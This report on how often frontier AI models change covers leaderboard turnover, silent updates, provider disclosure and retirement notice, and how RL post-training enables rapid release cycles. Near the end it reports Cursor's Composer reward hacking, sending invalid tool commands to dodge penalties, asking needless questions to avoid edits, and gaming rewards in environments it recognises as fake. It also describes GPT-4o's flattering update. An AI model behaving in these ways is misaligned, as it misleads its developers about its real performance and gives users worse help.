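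One possible sign of a faster pace since then is the top ECI score of 173, given in a later edition of Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the index's page for that model. The trend line reaches only 168.8 by early December, although its 90% range extends to 175.0. The same edition raised the score of Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, from 150 to 152, so part of the new record may come from refitting. Several more models would have to score above the line to show that progress had accelerated again.

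### Time at the top

Another measure of the pace is how long each model keeps the highest score. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it, according to Epoch AI. (Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, the date in the model's full name, but Anthropic released it four days later.) The lead then changed 17 times up to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days.

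The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as evidence of much fiercer competition, with smaller but more frequent jumps. The jumps have shrunk since the first reasoning models. In the September data, o1-mini and o1 each raised the top score by more than 6 points, and no later model up to June 2026 raised it by much more than 3.

The claim about competition is only partly right, because much of the turnover in the leading model came from OpenAI's own faster schedule. In seven of the 12 changes of leader after o1-mini, one OpenAI model replaced another. If we count by company rather than by model, OpenAI led for three stretches of about six or seven months each, with Google ahead for a few weeks between them.

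Close rivals shorten the time each model leads, just as extra developers shorten the pooled interval, and this can happen without any change in the rate of progress. Suppose a developer improves by 14 points a year and releases a model every 100 days. With no rivals, each model leads for 100 days, and its successor beats it by 3.8 points. If four equally good developers each keep that schedule and their releases are evenly spaced, each model leads for 25 days, and the next one beats it by just under 1 point. The top score rises by 14 points a year in both cases.

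How long a rival takes to catch up also depends on the leader's margin. A rival gaining 14 points a year needs six months to match a model 7 points ahead, but only about seven weeks to match one 2 points ahead. In August 2023, the best model from any other company in Epoch's data was 5 points below GPT-4. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was 2 points below GPT-6 Astra.

When models are this close, measurement error can decide which one leads. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top by 0.3 points. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. Epoch's analysis in early July put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and its September data put Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. The choice of index also matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied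 for first at 53 on its own scale.

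## How often do models change without a new name?

The release counts so far are based on model names, so they miss updates that don't come with a new name. For example, OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it a year earlier, but the flagship table lists that model only once.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects how it behaves for users and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. The weights don't have to change, so an unannounced change to a safety filter counts even though it involves no training.

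### Four changes that look the same to a user

If a familiar model starts giving different answers, any of these could be the cause:

| What changed | Example | New training? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights behind an alias | The developer points the name at a newly post-trained version | Yes |
| The instructions or routing | The developer rewrites the system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation) or sends more requests to a cheaper model | No |
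| The serving method | The developer stores the weights at lower numerical precision, or moves the model to different chips | No |
| A fault | A wrong server setting garbles some answers | No |

Only new weights require a new round of training, so only they are relevant to cycle time. But the new weights behind an existing name may belong to a model the developer has already released under its own name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 Google began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash, which it had released five weeks earlier. Counting that switch as another update would count Gemini 3.8 Flash twice.

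A model may also seem to change when it hasn't. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a poor one the next. Telling a real change from chance requires asking the same questions many times.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known early attempt to measure such changes. It compared how the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the same questions, and found large differences in mathematics, programming and the handling of sensitive questions.

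GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed an automatic check without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took the study as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that can't identify primes would get a perfect score by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They concluded that the model's usual answer had changed but its ability to identify primes hadn't.

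They had a similar objection to the programming result. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, so its output failed when the researchers ran it unedited. The test didn't check whether the code inside the marks was correct.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the paper, adding 500 non-primes to the test. GPT-4's accuracy on the new test fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, close to the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same answer. The March score doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the March version was just as bad. They attribute part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The programming result reversed when they removed the formatting marks, with 70% of the June programs passing, compared with 52% of the March programs.

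The critics were therefore right that the original test couldn't measure ability. But users' software would still have stopped working in June if it expected bare code, even though the code had improved.

The two GPT-4 versions were snapshots dated 14 March and 13 June, so OpenAI had a new version ready 91 days after launch. The next flagship with a new name, GPT-4 Turbo, came 237 days after GPT-4's launch.

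### GPT-4o: an update withdrawn within days

OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users quickly noticed that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

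OpenAI had combined several post-training changes that each looked helpful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to tell users about changes to ChatGPT's models even when they seemed small.

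OpenAI also states in the report that each of the five major updates to GPT-4o involved new post-training, so their frequency can be used to estimate how long a post-training cycle takes. The five updates came in the 347 days from GPT-4o's launch to 25 April 2025, or one every 69 days on average. OpenAI's flagships have come out at a similar rate in 2026, every 68 days on average.

The two figures measure different things, because the GPT-4o updates focused on personality and helpfulness and probably improved the model's abilities much less than a new flagship would. But the updates show that OpenAI could already post-train, test and deploy a new version about every ten weeks in 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration since then may come from OpenAI giving version numbers to updates it would once have made under an existing name.

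### Anthropic: worse answers from the same weights

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that answers had gotten worse. Many suspected that the company had degraded the models to save money. Anthropic denied this in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, and traced the problem to three overlapping infrastructure faults.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.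 The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, and could make the system skip the most probable next word.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. The faults produced different symptoms on different types of hardware, and its regular tests didn't pick up the decline that users were reporting. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. None of the three faults involved any training, but outsiders had even less information than Anthropic, and a new set of weights could have caused the same complaints.

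### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies on how well they document changes to their models after launch. All nine offer their own models through an API. The scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether customers can request a version that won't change and whether the company keeps a changelog. The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for a company without a chatbot.

| Provider | Points | Share of maximum |
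|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62% |
| Cohere | 22 | 63% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54% |
| Google | 18 | 49% |
| xAI | 15 | 41% |
| Mistral | 15 | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 41% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34% |
| Meta | 8 | 22% |

The nine providers document launches much better than later changes. Eight keep a changelog, but only three or four use it to describe changes in the behaviour of existing models (the paper gives both numbers). Two flag changes that affect safety. All nine put a version or date in their model names, but only five document a name that customers can rely on to keep referring to the same model. Only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

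Changes to chatbots are even harder to track, because none of the seven companies that run them discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using at a given time. People who use ChatGPT or Claude in a browser therefore can't look up whether the model has changed since yesterday.

One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. Meta's score may be low partly because the company limited its API to a preview or waiting list during parts of the study. The scores also measure only what a company discloses, not how often it changes its models.

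A model's behavior can also depend on which company runs it, since cloud providers offer other developers' models under the same names. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven such hosts. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API doesn't. Only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate labels every version with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can check months later that the version is identical. No other company in the study offers this, but Replicate's system shows that it is technically possible.

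### The same test a year later

Facchini had models act as venture-capital investors to test whether they stay the same over time. Each model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to offer. The founders differed only in their university and their name, with pronouns to match the name. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

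Three of the four models from the first round were no longer available in the same way a year later. Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash, Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 remained. Its name refers to a dated snapshot, so its weights should have stayed the same.

Its answers had nevertheless changed. In 2025, the model offered founders from elite universities an average of 16,950 euros more than other founders. In 2026, with identical prompts, the difference was 12,966 euros. A preference for founders with French names over those with white American names disappeared. When Facchini tested all nine effects together, the overall change was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. Five weeks later, the preference for elite universities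 was almost the same as in September 2026.

This is moderately good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI retrained the model. According to its documentation, OpenAI changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. The records from 2025 also don't include the name of the model that the server reported using. Answers can vary a lot even within one test. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a preference for elite universities that was more than 50% stronger in the second half of the September 2026 run than in the first.

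Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations within five weeks, between September and October 2026, and the change passed the strict test. The timing of the October run was also odd, with the first five repetitions taking 48 minutes and the remaining 20 taking only 18. Anthropic promises fixed weights for this name, but the promise doesn't cover how it serves the model, including routing and default settings. If Anthropic kept that promise, the change came from how it served the model, not from new training.

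### Xiaomi replaces a model after three days

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, launched mimo-v2.6-pro on 22 September 2026 and replaced it three days later with another model under the same name. The original model sometimes sent identical requests to outside software several times in one response. Xiaomi explained the change in a technical post two days after the replacement, according to Wu and colleagues.

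Anyone who tested mimo-v2.6-pro on 23 September and again on 26 September therefore tested two different models, but a list of releases would show only one. The speed of the fix suggests that small corrections can reach users within days, though Xiaomi may have started work on the new version before the launch.

Earlier in the year, Xiaomi had given similar updates their own labels. *MiMo-V2-Flash Release Note 2026/02/04* (2026) compares the original model with versions numbered 0112 and 0204, which appear to be dates 23 days apart. The success rate for using outside software rose from 44% in the original to 64% and then 97%. But on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, all three scored between 73% and 74% when answering without extended reasoning.

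### How much notice do customers get?

Developers eventually shut down even fixed snapshots. *When the Model Retires* (Facchini and Kim, 2026) compiles the notice that providers promise before a shutdown and the notice they have given.

| Provider | Promised notice | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised ones, about 2 weeks for previews | 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
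| Anthropic | 60 days | 60 to 114 days for Claude 3 models |
| Google | No fixed period for stable models, 2 weeks for previews | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models, 1 month for others | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Not documented for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised for the models in Facchini's study. OpenAI allows itself a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for its stable models and can later postpone that date. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or promises notice before it changes. The notice periods appear only in online documentation, which a provider can edit at any time.

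When Xiaomi retires a model, it first answers requests for the old name with the new model, at the new model's price, and later returns an error. On 21 October 2026 it discontinued MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro and moved their API service to the V2.6 family, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). V2.6 had been out for 29 days. Because redirected requests keep working, customers may not notice that the model has changed until the errors break their software.

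Many customers don't switch models until after the shutdown. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved open-source applications off retired models. He matched 3,933 of these changes to models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had shut down. After correcting for false matches, he estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. The typical delay was 39 days.

Not all of these applications were broken in the meantime. In a sample that two people checked by hand, 40% of the late changes were repairs to working products, while 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure. Some failures were hard to notice. For example, one application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything after its model disappeared. Kim's figures leave out private software and abandoned projects, so they can't show how common such failures are overall.

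Kim argues that longer notice leads to earlier migration. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, 14% of changes came late, compared with 79% to 97% for Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice. But the Assistants API was a way of building applications, not a model, and replacing it meant rewriting code, which may have made people plan ahead. Among OpenAI products with about six months' notice, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%, which overlaps heavily with the Anthropic range, so the evidence that a few extra months help is much weaker than the evidence from the Assistants API.

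In the open-source projects that Kim studied, only 8% of the changes that named a replacement for a retired model moved to a different company. Model developers can therefore retire old versions quickly without losing many of these customers.

### What outsiders can count

Providers' own changelogs allow the most reliable counts. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's public notes listed ten releases under the name deepseek-chat in 19 months, or about one every two months. SwiftAlerts counted only five major DeepSeek models since the start of 2023. Anyone who read the notes could see the ten releases, but a list of major models would miss many of them.

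Undocumented changes are much harder to count, and none of the 2026 studies counts them. Abraham and Bucknall leave this to future work because it would require continuous monitoring of APIs and changelogs. Repeated tests can show that behaviour has changed, but usually not whether the cause was new weights, a new safety filter or a fault. So a tester who detected four changes in a year couldn't conclude that the developer had trained four new versions.

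Any published number of silent updates is also likely to be too low, even if every change counted is real. Testers can find only changes that affect the tasks they test, and small changes are easy to miss. Suppose an update lowers a model's score on a task from 80% to 78%. A tester would need about 6,500 questions before the update and another 6,500 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level.

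Tests a year apart would also show five updates as a single difference, and they would miss an update that the developer released and withdrew between them. GPT-4o's flattering version was fully deployed for only about three days, so even weekly tests could have missed it. More frequent testing would help, but six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

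## Why can post-training be repeated in weeks?

OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o five times in the year after its launch, and Xiaomi replaced a new model within three days. Post-training can be this quick partly because the base model already exists, and partly because a reinforcement learning run consists of many short steps, which all follow the same procedure and each produce a complete model.

### One step of reinforcement learning

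The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of its RL in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took the base model of its earlier DeepSeek-V3 and used RL alone to train an experimental reasoning model, R1-Zero. In outline, each step went like this:

1. A program picked 32 questions, for example in mathematics, programming or logic.
2. The model wrote 16 separate answers to each question. Each complete attempt is called a rollout.
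3. Another program scored the rollouts. A maths answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't, and there was a separate reward for using the right format.
4. The program compared each rollout's score with the average for the same question. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. Training adjusted the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

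The next step began with the updated model. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Nobody had to write example answers to the questions, so training could run day and night.

The method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If a question's rollouts earn rewards r₁, r₂, …, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

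Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. The correct answer has three times as much effect as each wrong one. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one would have −1.73. An answer with the less common result therefore always has a larger effect than one with the more common result.

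*RePO* (2025) points out that if all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens when a task is far too easy or too hard. Developers therefore need harder tasks as a model improves.

DeepSeek later simplified the formula. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the advantage is only the reward minus the group's mean, which gives 0.75 and −0.25 in the example. This avoids the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation puts on questions that almost all or almost none of the rollouts get right. Both versions limit how much one update can change the probability of a token.

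### Where the time goes

Generating the rollouts usually takes the most time. A model writes an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, whereas an update can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models with RL, the machines that updated the weights spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts.

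Scoring time depends on the task. Checking a maths answer against a short reference is quick. For programming and tool use, a computer has to run the model's code or carry out its requests, which takes up most of the scoring time, according to *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026).

In synchronous training, each stage has to finish before the next one starts. If 511 answers are ready after two minutes and the last one takes ten, the update can't begin for ten minutes. Asynchronous training runs the stages at the same time on different machines. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a system in which some machines generate rollouts and add each one to a queue when it finishes. Another part of the system takes batches from the queue, updates the weights and sends the new weights back for later rollouts.

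If generation takes 8 minutes, scoring 1 minute and the update 3 minutes, a training step takes 12 minutes when they run one after another. Running all three at once on successive batches cuts the time between finished batches to 8 minutes, or less if the update doesn't have to wait for the slowest rollout.

*MOLT* (2026) compared synchronous and asynchronous training on a small model with 1.5 billion weights, using 16 GPUs (the chips developers train models on). Synchronous training took 164.8 hours for 12,000 updates, while asynchronous training took 68.6 hours, making it 2.4 times as fast. Halfway through the runs, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was almost the same, at 48.9% and 48.8%. The gain in speed may be different for a frontier model.

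A drawback of overlapping the stages is that the weights may change between when the model writes a rollout and when the system uses it for an update, so the update relies on output from a slightly older model. Synchronous runs can have the same problem. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time for R1-Zero and used them for 16 updates in a row, so the last update relied on answers from weights that were 15 updates old. For V3.2, DeepSeek excluded low-scoring rollouts if the current model had become too different from the one that wrote them, and found that this made some runs more stable.

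Ettinger and colleagues report that their improvements to the RL system made training four times as fast. Better software can therefore shorten a development cycle even without new chips.

### The base model already exists

Post-training is quick to repeat because developers start from an existing base model, can stop at any checkpoint, can branch several runs from the same base, and can add new tasks without repeating pre-training.

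A developer can save weeks by starting from an existing base model instead of pre-training a new one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, which works out to 54 days. DeepSeek then used the resulting base model for both R1-Zero and R1, the version it intended for users.

| Stage | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
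| V3 pre-training | 2,048 | 54 days | 2,664,000 |
| R1-Zero RL | 512 | 198 hours (8 days) | 101,000 |
| R1 training | 512 | about 80 hours (3 days) | 41,000 |

R1-Zero's RL took less than a sixth as long as V3's pre-training and ran on a quarter as many GPUs, so it used 1/26 as many GPU-hours. Pre-training V3 on the 512 GPUs used for RL would have taken about 217 days.

These times cover only successful training runs and leave out the earlier research, failed experiments and data preparation. The same is true of the times reported for Olmo 3, whose largest model has 32 billion weights. Ettinger and colleagues report that training its base model took about 47 days and post-training took nine, but they had already worked out the recipe on smaller models.

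Post-training can be much shorter for small, specialised models. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent built from Qwen3.5-9B, an existing open model with 9 billion weights. Training on worked examples took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, and RL took about 48 hours on 32. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume for their own chips, both stages would cost about $3,600 in total.

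### RL runs have become larger

DeepSeek's 2025 figures are no longer a good guide to the size of RL runs. The next table compares later models with earlier ones. Its rows measure slightly different things, so the general direction is more reliable than the exact ratios.

| Model | Report | What the figure covers | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | all post-training | 0.2% |
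| DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1 | January 2025 | both runs | about 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | all post-training | more than 10% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | the last 21 days of RL | about 11% |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also puts R1's share at about 5%, based on a slightly higher total of 147,000 GPU-hours. The Olmo share is an estimate based on the reported days and numbers of GPUs. DeepSeek gives only the lower limit for V3.2. It argues that open models had fallen behind partly because their developers spent too little on post-training.

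A larger share of computing power also means more days of training. The first Olmo 3 Think model had about five days of RL. Ettinger and colleagues then ran RL for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. The total of about 26 days is more than half as long as the base model took, though on less than a quarter as many GPUs as the main part of pre-training.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable figures. If their RL runs have grown in the same way, a full run may now take weeks or months, even with many more machines. They could still release new versions often, because they don't have to wait for a run to finish.

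### Stopping a run and continuing it later

A developer usually sets the length of pre-training in advance. It reduces the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, as the run approaches its end. Stopping early can therefore leave the model short of its planned final quality. Developers can still depart from the plan, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they stopped training their 32-billion-weight model at 5.5 trillion of a planned 5.93 trillion tokens.

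An RL run does not need a planned end. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment* kept the learning rate constant and stopped each run after a fixed time, 20 hours for models with 4 billion weights and 40 hours for models with 8 billion. It then used the checkpoint that had scored best. A commercial developer could do the same when it has a release date to meet.

One RL run can produce two releases. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best RL run for three more weeks to produce Olmo 3.1. They didn't need to train a new base model or restart post-training.

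### Several models from one base

Training runs that start from the same base model can run in parallel. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and search, all from one base checkpoint. It then trained the final model on examples the specialists generated, which made it perform almost as well as they did. More RL closed most of the remaining gap. If each specialist takes two weeks to train, all six can be trained in two weeks with enough machines.

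For its next generation, DeepSeek still trains specialists with RL, but it replaced the final round of RL with on-policy distillation, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In this method, the final model writes its own answers and learns to choose words more like the specialists would.

DeepSeek also made a second product from the V3.2 base, V3.2-Speciale, by training only on reasoning tasks and reducing the penalty for long answers.

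A company can even build on another developer's base. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an open model by Moonshot AI. It is also working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total computing power. Reusing the Kimi base lets Cursor keep releasing better models while that longer project continues.

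### Adding tasks without repeating pre-training

Developers can add new RL tasks directly to the next post-training run. For V3.2, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments (simulated settings where a model can use tools and see the results) and 85,000 accompanying prompts. None of these required a new base model.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*. In one type of task, a model removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to write it again. The program's existing tests show whether Composer succeeded, so Cursor can turn ordinary software into large numbers of tasks that a computer can score.

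Some changes do need more pre-training, but not necessarily from scratch. V3.2 introduced a way to process long texts with less compute. DeepSeek added it to an existing checkpoint and continued pre-training on about 946 billion tokens, around 6% of the 14.8 trillion it had used for V3.

### Do Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash share a base model?

Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026 and 3.7 Flash on 13 August. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the newer model scored 65% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, up from 49% for the older one. Scores for reading charts and understanding long videos changed by only about a point. This pattern would fit a new round of post-training on the same base model, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

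Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model's official description, gives better evidence. It states that 3.7 Flash "is based on" 3.6 Flash and refers readers to the older model's description for the architecture, training data and hardware. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) says that model is based on 3.5 Flash.

Four earlier Google DeepMind model cards trace the series back to Gemini 3 Pro: the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026).

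| Model | Document published | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

Google uses "based on" loosely, though, so the phrase doesn't prove that two models have the same base. Flash-Lite is a fast, cheap model and almost certainly smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't simply be the same weights with more training. Google may have trained it to imitate the larger model.

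3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash also share a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, so there is no sign that Google added newer data between them. Google DeepMind warns that in some subjects 3.7 Flash knows nothing after January 2025, the cutoff for the original Gemini 3 family. This mix of cutoffs is what we would expect if Google had added recent data to an older model instead of training a new one from scratch.

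3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash therefore very likely share a base model, but Google hasn't explicitly confirmed it. The short gap between their releases is only weak evidence for this, because teams can work in parallel.

### Composer: new weights every few hours

Cursor has documented the fastest cycle so far. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on users' reactions and can deploy a new checkpoint about every five hours. That would allow four or five updates a day under one product name.

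Cursor begins each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. It converts users' reactions into rewards and uses these to update the weights. It then runs its regular tests on the new checkpoint, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If it finds no significant decline, it deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting data again.

The short cycle also helps keep rollouts from becoming outdated, since nearly all the data comes from the version Cursor is about to train. But users' reactions are an unreliable measure of quality, so each update needs a very large amount of data. A company with few users couldn't easily copy this method.

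Cursor still does most of its RL in simulated programming environments, which reproduce a computer much better than they reproduce the person using it. Simulations can also distort what a model learns. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then tries tricks to earn a higher reward.

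Training on real users doesn't prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in a way its developer didn't intend. In one of two cases Jackson and colleagues describe, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because this let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting those examples as failures.

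The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits to a user's code, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

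A checkpoint can pass its tests and still behave worse with users, as happened with GPT-4o's flattering update. Cursor can correct such a mistake quickly, but some users will already have worked with the faulty version.

The measured improvements were small. Cursor gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different groups of users. With the improved version, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response times by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many five-hour cycles this took. The results suggest that live training made Composer somewhat more useful and faster, but they don't show that it could solve harder programming problems.

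## How much of the recent capability gain comes from reinforcement learning?

Open models with published scores from before and after reinforcement learning (RL) often show large gains in mathematics, programming and search, and smaller or no gains on work the training didn't target. RL's share of the improvement is much harder to estimate for closed models, because their developers usually changed several things at once.

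### The same base model before and after RL

The only post-training DeepSeek's R1-Zero had was RL, so its whole gain over its base model came from RL. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of that rise reflects a low starting point, since a base model often fails to give its answer in a usable form.

DeepSeek trained R1, the version for users, in alternating rounds of worked examples and RL, and tested the model after each round. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

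| After this stage | AIME 2024 | SWE-Bench Verified | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worked examples | 59.0 | 39.6 | 50.1 |
| First RL stage | 74.0 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| More worked examples | 78.1 | 45.6 | 62.1 |
| Second RL stage | 79.8 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

The first RL stage, which rewarded correct reasoning, added 15 points on AIME and less than 6 on AlpacaEval. The second, which also rewarded answers people would prefer, added less than 2 points on AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval. In both stages, scores rose most on benchmarks close to what the rewards measured.

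The first row shows that RL doesn't account for all of the gain. Training the same base model on a few thousand worked examples raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59%. But DeepSeek uses reasoning that emerged in R1-Zero to train other models, so an earlier RL run may have contributed to those examples.

R1's advantage is smaller on a broad index. In December 2025, Epoch AI scored R1 at 139.3 on the ECI, 2.8 points above DeepSeek-V3, and the ranges for the two scores overlap. Epoch used a version of V3 that came out two months after R1, so the comparison may understate what RL added.

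DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because each attempt took too long to check, and it reports no large improvement over V3 there. Later projects have applied RL to longer tasks of this kind:

| Model | Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | TREC-Biogen (biomedical search) | 66.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Appearance of graphics made with HTML code | 55.6 | 64.5 |
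| Nemotron 3.5 Super | SWE-bench Pro V2 (programming) | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 73.3 | 72.8 |

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) shows that gains from reinforcement learning can be uneven even within programming. The model improved by 5.2 points on one benchmark and not at all on another, although the same software ran both tests. The 95% range for the second result is −2.7 to +1.8 points, so a gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely.

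*KARL* (2026), the source of the GLM result, found a similar limit. The version trained only on biomedical search scored 42.2 on BrowseComp-Plus, a different search test, slightly below its starting model's 44.7. Training on both tasks together raised both scores.

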